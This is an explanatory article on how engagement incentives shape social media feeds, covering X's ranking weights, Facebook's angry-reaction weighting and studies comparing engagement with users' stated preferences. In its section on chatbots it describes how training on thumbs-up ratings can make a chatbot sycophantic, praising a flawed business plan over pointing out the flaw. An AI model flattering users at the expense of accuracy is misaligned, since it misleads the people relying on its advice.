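# Engagement incentives on social media and AI platforms, and the case for legal minimum safety standards

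## How feeds and chatbots choose what people see, and who pays

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (Twitter until July 2023) show each user a feed, a list of posts or videos that software selects and orders for that person. AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use a language model to generate each answer in a conversation. The companies behind both closely track engagement, meaning measurable user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares, watch time and return visits.

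Engagement brings these companies money, more directly for some than for others. Incentive misalignment is the usual term for a gap between what earns a platform money and what is good for its users or for other people. There is no gap when someone enjoys a cooking video and stays for a second one, because both the viewer and the platform benefit. But the platform earns the same from a post that holds people's attention and leaves them worse off, or one that pleases its audience while harming someone else. Several countries now have laws that require platforms to limit such harms, and people disagree sharply about whether those laws are justified.

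### Who pays

A platform with a free feed sells its users' attention to advertisers, who pay each time an ad appears or each time someone clicks on it, usually through an automatic auction that runs while the feed loads. Advertising brings in nearly all the revenue of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. A platform's advertising income is roughly the number of users, times the minutes each one spends, times the ads per minute, times the average price of an ad. Showing more ads per minute annoys people, so longer visits are an attractive way to increase that income. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics gives the same account of Twitter in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*: engaging posts keep people logged in, so they see more ads.

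Advertisers care what their ads appear beside, which works somewhat against the incentive to maximize engagement. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post explaining the code X published in August 2026, describes a step after ranking that separates posts that are safe for brands from those that aren't, and can reorder the feed so that ads appear only next to the safe ones.

Some platforms share revenue with creators, the people who make the posts and videos. YouTube pays qualifying creators more than half of the advertising revenue from their full-length videos, and X also has a revenue-sharing programme. Members of X's programme have an obvious reason to study how the ranking works, as Social Media Today noted when X published its August code. Some users also pay for reach. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed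 us its algorithm* that Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the ranking scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four.

YouTube's history shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change was made for users or for revenue. Its early recommendations relied heavily on how often people clicked on a video. Around 2011 and 2012, the company switched to watch time and the length of the whole visit. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, give two explanations. The first is that relying on clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and watch time was a better sign that viewers found a video worth finishing. The second is that longer visits lead directly to more ads, and YouTube was then trying to make its advertising business work at scale. Both explanations are probably true.

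Chatbot companies have so far relied mainly on subscriptions, along with fees from businesses that build on their models. A flat monthly fee creates a different incentive from advertising. A subscriber who chats for ten hours pays the same as one who asks a single question, but costs more to serve because every answer uses computing power. The company needs subscribers to renew at the end of the month. Advertising brings a chatbot's incentives closer to those of a feed. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, starting with American users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. Anthropic said a few weeks later that Claude would remain ad-free.

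### How a ranking system orders a feed

The simplest feed is reverse-chronological. It shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and involves no prediction. Researchers often compare ranked feeds with it to study the effects of ranking. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes a recent example, an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users.

Most large platforms instead use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, according to a statistical model. Twitter's version is the best documented, because the company released much of its code on 31 March 2023. Narayanan judged it to be a standard system of the kind most major platforms run. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, reconstructed it, and it worked roughly like this:

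1. Each time a user opened the feed, the software gathered about 1,500 candidate tweets, half of them from accounts the user followed and the rest from strangers. A simple model then trimmed the pool.
2. A neural network took in several thousand facts about the user, the author, the tweet and past engagement. For each candidate it estimated the probability of each of several actions, including a like, a retweet, a reply, a click on the author's profile and a complaint.
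3. The software multiplied each probability by a fixed weight.
4. It added up the results to get one score per tweet.
5. It sorted the tweets by score, highest first.

The gathering step exists because of scale. The largest platforms hold hundreds of millions of items, and no ranking model can score all of them every time someone opens an app. Steps 2 to 4 amount to one line:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

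Li and Gao distinguish between the probabilities and the weights in that product. The probabilities are forecasts that can be checked against what users later do. The weights are the company's judgment of how much each kind of reaction is worth. Two platforms with equally good forecasts could therefore run very different feeds.

Twitter changed the weights often, so it stored them separately from the released code and had to publish them separately. Publishing them made Twitter the first major platform to disclose its engagement formula, according to Narayanan. It withheld the trained models and the user data on privacy grounds, so outsiders could not run the formula to find out why a particular tweet had reached a particular person.

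### A worked example

In the 2023 weights, a like counted 0.5, a retweet 1.0 and a reply 13.5. (CSMaP's piece relays a reading in which a reply is worth 27 retweets. That probably reflects the first version of the file, which Twitter had already revised once by the time Narayanan wrote.) Take two posts competing for the top of one person's feed, with invented probabilities:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
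|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 10% | 1% | 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185 |
| Insulting | 2% | 8% | 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 13.5 = 1.09 |

The insulting post ranks first with almost six times the score, although the user is only one-fifth as likely to like it. A furious reply has the same weight as a kind one. A quarrel with the post's author can raise the score further. PostEverywhere, a company that sells social media software, lists a weight of 75 in the 2023 code for a reply that the post's author then engages with. A 2% chance of such an exchange would add 1.5 points, more than the two posts' combined scores.

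The example leaves out the negative weights in PostEverywhere's list, which are −74 for negative feedback, such as tapping "not interested", and −369 for a report. The insulting post leads by 0.905 points. It would lose that lead if the user were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to give negative feedback on it than on the friendly post, or a quarter of a percentage point more likely to report it. So the formula can favour an insulting post only if the people who dislike it mostly reply or scroll past, and seldom give negative feedback or report it.

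Insults also don't always attract replies. In Li and Gao's collection of posts about the 2024 US election, posts with angry or disgusted language drew a slightly larger share of retweets and a smaller share of replies than other posts. Retweets also raise the score, but with a weight of 1.0, they raise it far less than replies do.

The weights multiply the predicted probability that one viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted, so they are not an exchange rate between actions. After the August 2026 release set the weight for a report at −234, many users wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains the error and adds that, according to comments in the code, the weights partly compensate for how common each action is. Replies are rarer than likes, so the predicted chance of a reply needs a larger multiplier to affect the order of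 posts. A score six times higher also does not bring six times the audience. Narayanan warned that the scores have no such direct meaning, because reach depends on how users respond to what they see and how the system then responds to them.

### What X has published since 2023

Elon Musk, who owns X, promised in 2023 to keep the public code up to date. According to Social Media Today, that never happened, and the original release was only partial. X published code for a new system in January 2026, and Musk said further releases would follow every four weeks, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. The new ranking model is related to Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI, but Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* called it unclear what part Grok plays in deciding which posts get priority.

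The arithmetic stayed the same. In the documentation that accompanied its code in May 2026, X (2026) listed fifteen predicted actions, from likes to reports, and the same weighted sum, but no weights. Those came in August, when X cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in that version, and describes a bonus of 15 on the reply weight for original posts by "mutuals", people who follow each other. The two example posts then score as follows:

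| Weights | Like | Reply | Friendly post | Insulting post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.185 | 1.09 |
| August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| August 2026, original post by a mutual | 0.5 | 20 | 0.25 | 1.61 |

The order never changes, and for most posts the gap shrinks, but between accounts that follow each other a likely reply now counts for more than it did in 2023. Li and Gao put the August weights for likes, retweets, replies and quotes into their simulation and found that the ranking of posts hardly changed. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.995 with the old one, where 1 would mean no change. Later ranking steps adjust the raw scores. For example, a stranger's post keeps 75% of its score, and an author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5%.

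X keeps changing the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who goes through each release, put the like weight at 0.708 in early December 2026. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from −43.2 in August to −55.72. X has also written labels for posts that fish for replies, and a labelled post is supposed to get no credit for its predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that this rule was live. If it is, it addresses part of the problem in the worked example, but a post that provokes an argument without fishing for replies could still get credit for them.

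Most other platforms keep their weights confidential. The general method carries over to them, but the numbers may not.

### What people do and what they say they want

This kind of ranking system relies on revealed preference, what users appear to want based on their behaviour, rather than stated preference, what they say they want when asked. According to Gamba and colleagues, engineers had practical reasons to favour behaviour. It produces far more data than ratings do, it avoids the problem that two people who like something equally may rate it differently, and it records what people do rather than what they say.

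Behaviour includes things people do in spite of themselves. Narayanan was glad to find that Twitter's 2023 formula apparently ignored how long a user paused over a tweet, since rewarding pauses promotes posts that people cannot help staring at but would never choose to share. X has since added viewing time. Its weight in August 2026 was small, at 0.004 per second, so about two minutes of predicted viewing counted as much as a like predicted with certainty. X also collects some stated preferences, through the "not interested" button and an occasional survey in the feed. These can conflict with behaviour. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises a Stanford-led study which found that X's ranking wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

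### How a chatbot differs

A feed selects from posts that other people have written, whereas a chatbot writes the content itself, a fragment of a word at a time, with each fragment depending on the conversation so far. Because it has no pool of posts to sort, a chatbot has no direct counterpart to the feed's ranking formula.

People's reactions shape a chatbot during training. A developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, then commonly refines it with human judgments. People compare pairs of answers, or users tap a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A second model learns from those choices to predict which answers people will approve of, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce more of them. Predicted approval therefore shapes the chatbot much as predicted engagement orders a feed.

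Training a chatbot on enough thumbs-up votes can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw, an answer that praises the plan may well get more thumbs-up than one that points out the flaw. Developers can counter this by having raters score accuracy as well. Sycophancy is harder to remove than a bad weight in a feed. X can change its reply weight by editing one number, but a tendency learned in training is spread across the whole model, so the developer may have to retrain it.

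## Why engagement is a poor measure of what people value

Companies cannot directly observe what people value, so they use a proxy measure, which is something they can count instead. For feeds they use predicted replies, and for chatbots, predicted thumbs-up ratings. Engagement is a reasonable proxy up to a point. People tend to click on things that interest them, and a feed that ignored clicks altogether would probably be worse. Problems start when a company tries to maximize engagement.

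Engagement is subject to Goodhart's law, which is popularly stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target." The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary targets in 1975. Selecting posts by a measure can be enough to cause this problem. Suppose that comments usually mean a post interested people. Software that searches millions of posts for those likely to get the most comments will find some very interesting posts, but it will also find posts that start quarrels, and it may find more of them the harder it searches.

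People also change their behaviour once they know what a platform measures. Facebook used to count any comment, even a single full stop, as worth 15 likes, and people posted full stops to push posts up the feed. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported this in the Washington Post, based on internal documents. Facebook stopped counting one-character comments in 2020.

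Engagement can be a poor measure of value in at least three ways. Someone may watch short videos on impulse until one in the morning and regret it the next day. Someone may reply to a post because it is appalling, and the software may treat the angry reply as interest and show them similar posts. Or someone may enjoy a post that mocks their neighbours' religion, and still enjoy it on reflection, even though it harms the neighbours. Better information about what users want could help with the first two problems but not the third, where the harm falls on other people.

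### The impulsive self and the reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models the gap between impulse and reflection mathematically. It starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host has to decide whether to refill the bowl, but the guest may love chips or may be hoping that someone will take them away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without worrying.

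In the model, each user has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, based on how worthwhile an average visit is. Once the app is open, each item may tempt the impulsive self, and if it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The reflective self gets to decide only after an item that doesn't tempt. Four quantities determine what happens:

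- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- *v* is the average value of an item while the reflective self still wants more.
- *W* is the value of what the user could have been doing instead.
- *p* is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

Without temptation, *p* is zero and the average session is 1/(1 − *q*) items long, where *q* is the chance of continuing after each item. If one feed has a *q* of 0.9 and each item is worth 0.2 units after subtracting the value of the user's time, the average session is 10 items long and worth 2 units. If another feed has a *q* of 0.5 and each item is worth 2 units, the average session is only 2 items long but worth 4 units. A company comparing session lengths would choose the first feed, even though its sessions are worth half as much. The first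 feed might, for example, offer a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

Temptation adds a second phase to the visit. After the reflective self has had enough, the user stays for as long as the items keep tempting, which is *p*/(1 − *p*) more items on average. Each of them costs *W* and gives nothing back. The totals are:

items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

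value per visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Take the better of the two feeds above, with *q* at 0.5, *v* at 3 and *W* at 1, and make it steadily more tempting without changing anything else:

| Chance that an item tempts (*p*) | Items per visit | Value per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 11 if the user visits | −5, so the user stops visiting |

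Sessions triple in length while their value falls to nothing. Beyond 0.8, the user expects each visit to do more harm than good and stops opening the app. A company that watches only session length would see steady progress and then lose the user without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this with heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts. They also prove that, when only temptation varies, the feed with the longest sessions always gives the user zero value.

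In this model, maximizing engagement gives the user nearly the best possible feed if no item is very tempting and all items are about equally valuable. If more tempting items are also more enjoyable, some temptation can be good for the user, up to a point. But the company can't tell from session lengths which situation it is in.

The company in the model has no advertisers and wants only to make its users happy. A gap between engagement and what users value can therefore exist even when a company's incentives match its users' interests, and a platform that switched from advertising to subscriptions could still have it. A company that earns more the longer users stay has an additional reason not to look for this gap.

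One objection to the model is that it treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's real ones, though some people plan more self-improvement than they actually want. It also assumes that users can judge how worthwhile an average visit will be, and it leaves out how past use can build a craving. More importantly, the model is theoretical, so it shows how session length can be a poor measure of value, but not how often this happens on a real platform.

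### What Twitter users said about their feeds in 2023

One way to test whether engagement reflects what people value is to show them posts from their own feeds and ask. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each person, using a browser extension, and the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

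The table shows the main differences between the engagement-based feed and the reverse-chronological feed in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out values are. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would make the average tweet in the engagement-based feed angrier than about 68% of tweets in the reverse-chronological feed.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
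| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or the reader's own side | +0.24 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger rose to 0.75 standard deviations. Readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey, when they saw the engagement-based feed. The researchers had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that people return to things that make them feel good.

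The last two rows are the most relevant to whether engagement measures what people value. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement-based ranking, so judged by their behaviour, users preferred it. When asked, users preferred its tweets only slightly, and they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen by default. Engagement seems to have been a passable measure of what users valued, except for political tweets.

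Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the answers. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This stated-preference feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based feed, and more happiness.

Its drawback was that nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side, so a modest adjustment may be enough to fix this.

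The pool of tweets was small, and engagement ranking had picked about half of it, so civil tweets from political opponents may have been scarce. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. They also had to rate every tweet, whereas most people scroll past many. Ratings by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, gave similar results for the content of the tweets, so the readers' biases are less likely to explain the differences. The ratings cannot establish whether the feed had lasting effects on people, which requires experiments that alter their feeds.

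### Personal values and replies on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) asked about people's general values instead of their opinion of each post. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each person filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. A language model trained on human judgments then labelled the values that posts expressed.

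A browser extension collected posts from the accounts each person followed and recorded which of those posts X's ranking promoted into the "For You" feed. The researchers then compared three orderings of the 19 values: by how much they mattered to the person, by how common they were in posts from followed accounts, and by how much the ranking promoted them. They measured the similarity between orderings with a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones.

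People's values had a correlation of 0.30 with the posts of the accounts they followed, but −0.15 with what the ranking promoted. The correlation with promoted content was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but very slightly positive for Republicans (0.04), so the mismatch for Republicans is doubtful.

A correlation of −0.15 is weak, and it describes how the ranking selects from followed accounts. If those accounts match someone's values, the feed could still match those values fairly well despite the ranking. But a ranking system that had learned what people care about should produce a positive correlation.

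Ranking posts by engagement can favour the kinds of engagement that least reflect people's values. Epstein and colleagues measured people's values and compared them with the posts they engaged with over the next 24 hours. Likes and reposts correlated with people's values (0.22 to 0.41). Replies barely did for Republicans (0.06), and the correlation was slightly negative for Democrats (−0.07). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but the ranking weights X published in 2023 strongly favoured them.

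The researchers suggest a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike, and the software selects more such posts because those people reply to them. The loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The personal engagement data covered only 961 actions by 149 people, and 6.8% of those actions would be about 65 replies. The study was also observational, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Epstein said in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that the difference between the parties may instead arise because X has more right-wing content, or because Democrats are more inclined to argue with posts they disagree with.

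Comments from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, also support the existence of the loop. Responding to the study in August 2026, he said that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", posts meant to provoke anger, and that X had known that angry replies led people to see more of it. He also said that the bonus for replies to friends' posts, which X added in July, cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He made that claim in a post on X, without data that would let outsiders check it. If he is right, the 2024 figures come from a feed that X has since changed a good deal.

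### Facebook's angry reaction

Facebook had run into the same problem years earlier. In 2017 it was worried that people were posting and talking to each other less, so it began to count each of the five emoji reactions it had recently added to the like button ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") as worth five likes. According to Merrill and Oremus, Facebook reasoned that a reaction took an extra step and so showed that a post had made a stronger impression. An "angry" reaction showed this as much as a "love" reaction did. One employee warned at the time that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait.

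Facebook announced a larger change in January 2018. It would now rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, presented this as a shift towards connecting with people, which he contrasted with "consuming media in isolation" (Mosseri, 2018, *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he was changing the goal he set for his product teams, and Fortune (2018) reported that people would probably spend less time on the site as a result. The change was therefore not simply an attempt to increase the time people spent on Facebook.

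But Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) metric still measured meaning by counting interactions. A reply could be worth up to 30 likes. Facebook built the first version in just over a month, according to CNN, and someone at the company asked in an internal note how anyone could use rigorous research to set the weights in that time. A spokeswoman said that significant research had gone into MSI, that the company had tested several versions, and that the change was not a "sea change" because likes, comments and shares had already counted.

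According to Nieman Lab (2021), a 2019 report found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive subjects such as abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many publishers' pages. Zuckerberg had once publicly encouraged people to use the angry reaction to show dislike, but each use was a signal to the software to show that person similar posts more often.

In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of each reaction, such as "love" or "angry", to that of four likes. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Employees proposed giving different reactions different weights, but at the last minute the company dropped a plan to do so worldwide. There were some grounds for caution. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that protest movements against corrupt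 governments may depend on it. In 2020 Facebook lowered all reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

For three years, Facebook gave weight to anger as a sign of engagement. After it stopped, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, with no measurable change in their activity. Facebook was adjusting other weights at around the same time, so those changes may account for some of the improvement.

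Reason objected that coverage of the documents had left out the "love" reaction, which carried the same weight as "angry" and which people used about 25 times as often (11 billion clicks a week against 429 million). This fairly corrects the idea that anger drove the whole feed, but a post that drew mostly angry reactions still got the full fivefold boost, however popular "love" was elsewhere. Facebook also defended the 2018 change by pointing to the longer history of partisan divisions, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The documents don't refute that, since they mostly concern what the feed promoted.

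Weights like these also make some people count more than others. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, interpret the 2018 change as both rewarding active engagement and personalizing the feed more. They built a small news ranking in which a click added one point to an article's popularity and an optional "highlight", which stood in for a like or a share, could add up to 100 more.

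People with more extreme views highlighted more, so their favourite articles rose, and readers with more moderate views saw and clicked on them more often. The researchers found this in simulations and in experiments with hundreds of participants. They measured clicks, not changes in opinion. Even if every reaction were sincere, the total would mostly reflect the people who react the most.

### A proposal to stop rewarding likes on their own

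Facebook tried to fix the problem by changing the weights. Li and Gao, who reconstructed X's ranking, argue that no set of weights will solve it, because any weighted sum lets one reaction make up for the lack of another. They call this "engagement fungibility". For example, a post that hardly anyone will discuss can still rank highly on likes and retweets.

One study classes replies and quote posts as thoughtful, because both take reading and writing, and likes and retweets as instant reactions. It compared election tweets with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of all replies, retweets and quotes for tweets linking to low-credibility news sources, and 46% for those linking to high-credibility ones. In the study's simulation, about three-quarters of 2,083 alternative sets of weights shifted relative exposure towards the low-credibility sources.

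Their proposal is to multiply the usual score by a "gate":

final score = usual score × gate

The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the weighted predictions for replies and quotes, and equals 0.5 when they reach a threshold the platform chooses. A large number of predicted likes would count fully as a sign of quality only if the software also predicted that people would respond at length. The platform wouldn't have to decide which posts are true.

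In the simulation, the gate cut low-credibility sources' share of exposure by 5% at a threshold of 1 and by 8% at a threshold of 2, without reducing expected engagement. More than 98% of the posts in the top fifth of the ranking stayed there, so most people would hardly notice.

These effects are modest and concern sources, not the truth of individual posts. When the researchers had a language model rate the claims in 400 tweets, the gate demoted the misleading ones slightly less than the others. Tweets that X's users had flagged with fact-checking notes also depended less on instant reactions than similar tweets.

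The assumption that replies are thoughtful is a bigger problem. In Epstein's data, replies matched people's values worse than likes or reposts did. For the two invented posts in the earlier worked example, predicted replies add 1.08 points to the insulting post and 0.135 to the friendly one under the 2023 weights. The insulting post therefore gets the higher gate value at any threshold, and its lead over the friendly post grows.

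The two sets of findings are compatible because credible sources and personal values are different measures. But a platform that adopted the gate to favour credible news could see more quarrels. It would need a way to tell considered replies from angry ones before treating replies as evidence of quality.

### Whether surveys mislead too

Much of this evidence depends on believing what people say. Economists have traditionally put more trust in what people do, because survey answers may not predict behaviour and respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Perhaps someone who asks for documentaries but watches pranks prefers pranks, and merely thinks documentaries sound more respectable. If so, the survey answer would be misleading, and the feed would be showing that person what they prefer.

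In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished between content that draws engagement and content that an ideal feed should prioritize, but their choices partly reflected concerns about what other people ought to see, not just their own tastes. A large gap between stated preferences and engagement also doesn't show which is right. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that when people configured feeds around their chosen values, the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with the engagement-based order, but a sceptic could accept that finding and still think engagement is the better measure of what people value.

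Participants in the 2023 Twitter study, though, asked for fewer posts from their political opponents but kept posts attacking those opponents. Someone trying to impress a researcher would more likely have asked for civil debate. The values that people reported to Epstein's team also predicted whom they followed and what they liked and reposted. Following and reposting are public, so some of that behavior may be for show too, but the link makes it hard to dismiss the stated values as empty talk.

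*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* tested this more directly by comparing how people responded to recommendations based on what they actually wanted and on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the "actual" recommendations and enjoyed them more, which supports using clicks as a measure. But they felt the "ideal" recommendations made better use of their time, and they were more willing to pay for that service and more inclined to use it again.

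Milli and her co-authors describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven content-ranking platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. Retention measures behaviour, so their agreement should carry some weight even with someone who distrusts surveys. However, it is a consensus among insiders, and the platforms have reasons to present themselves well.

A platform can use both surveys and engagement data. It collects too few survey answers to rank every post by them, but Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest using them to check whether engagement is a good guide. If changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction, the platform can keep relying on behaviour, and if satisfaction falls, it should rely on behaviour less. It could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. Minimizing regretted time shouldn't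 be its only goal, though, because people who never open the app have none, and the platform could reach that goal by driving users away.

Even if users answer honestly, surveying only them about their feeds leaves out other people whom the posts may harm. Economists call harm to someone outside a transaction an externality. The attacks that remained in the stated-preference feed may be an example, because readers were content to see them but the survey didn't include the people attacked.

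## What engagement ranking changes in feeds and in people

Critics of engagement-based ranking tend to claim that it fills feeds with outrage, that the outrage changes the people who see it, and that a better ranking would undo the damage. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a feed can show more outrage without changing its readers much, and a feed with less outrage may have drawbacks.

### More outrage in the feed

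In a study published in Nature in 2026, William Brady of Northwestern University and his co-authors built their own feed rankings on Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter that lets outsiders write feeds for its members. Researchers who audit Twitter or X, as Milli and colleagues and Epstein and colleagues did, have to work with the platform's existing software.

Researchers recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who were active on Bluesky and randomly assigned each person one of three feeds for eight weeks around the US presidential election of November 2024. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, in imitation of X and Facebook. Another showed the newest posts first. The researchers designed the third, "diversified extremity", to give less room to the most extreme users.

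The engagement-based feed contained more outrage and politics than the reverse-chronological one. These two categories increased the most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. The 80% figure probably describes outrage alone, because Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, reports a 57.3% rise in political posts after the election. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts were political. If the reverse-chronological feeds had a similar share, a 57% rise would make well over a third of the engagement-based feed political. Only 6% of Bluesky posts were toxic, so most of the feed could stay civil even after a large percentage increase in toxicity.

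People with the engagement-based feed overestimated how much others in their network disliked the opposing party. They also misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts, though the university's two accounts disagree on the direction of the error. According to the longer account, in Kellogg Insight, participants thought others were less tolerant of toxic posts than they really were. Brady suggests that participants often saw toxic posts alongside angry replies, which they took as a sign of disapproval. The Kellogg Insight account fits better with the university's remark that the direction of the error surprised the researchers.

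Participants' own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. Hardly any of them engaged with toxic posts in the first place. A small group of users writes most of the extreme posts and reacts to them, and the ranking then shows those posts to everyone else.

Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers' software only imitated commercial ranking, so the percentages may not carry over to other platforms. The mix of posts that ranking favours does vary. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two feeds that X offered users in 2023. Ranking raised the share of political posts only from 46.5% to 50.2%, but it raised the share from entertainment accounts from 42% to 52% and cut the share from news organizations from 27% to 11%.

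Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* that Facebook's ranking in late 2020 showed people less politics and less content from untrustworthy sources than a reverse-chronological feed did, but more posts with incivility or slurs. Engagement ranking therefore doesn't always favour politics or misinformation. The evidence that it favours hostile language is more consistent, with similar results from Twitter, Facebook and Bluesky.

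### The Meta experiments of 2020

Guess and his co-authors mainly wanted to know whether feeds change people, and their results are the best-known evidence that feeds don't. They worked with Meta, which gave them access that outside researchers rarely get. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they replaced the usual feeds of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with reverse-chronological ones.

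These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw substantially different content, but the researchers found no significant change in their political knowledge, in how far apart they stood on issues, or in affective polarization (dislike of the opposing political side). Related experiments from the same election gave similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes an experiment that reduced what people saw from sources that shared their politics. Other experiments removed reshared posts or political advertisements. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

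*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) objected that Meta had altered the ordinary feed during the experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes, which it internally called "break-glass" measures, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and his co-authors did not report these changes. Their comparison group may therefore have seen less untrustworthy news than Facebook users normally do.

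Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Meta's data to estimate the effect. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. The original study reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the reverse-chronological one.

The emergency measures might account for almost half of the difference between the feeds, but probably not all of it. The ranked feed had about 59 units of untrustworthy content for every 100 in the reverse-chronological feed. If the measures had cut the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, ordinary ranking would have shown 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78 units, which is still 22% less than the reverse-chronological feed. This estimate is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and nobody outside Meta knows exactly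 when most of the measures applied. Election rumours may also have surged in those weeks and hidden a larger effect of the measures.

The original researchers replied in a letter that Science published alongside the critique. Their paper had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Michael Wagner, an independent observer of the project, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much, Courthouse News reported. But public details of the changes are limited. A leaked memo from the congressional inquiry into the attack on the Capitol describes only 12 of the 63 measures, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*.

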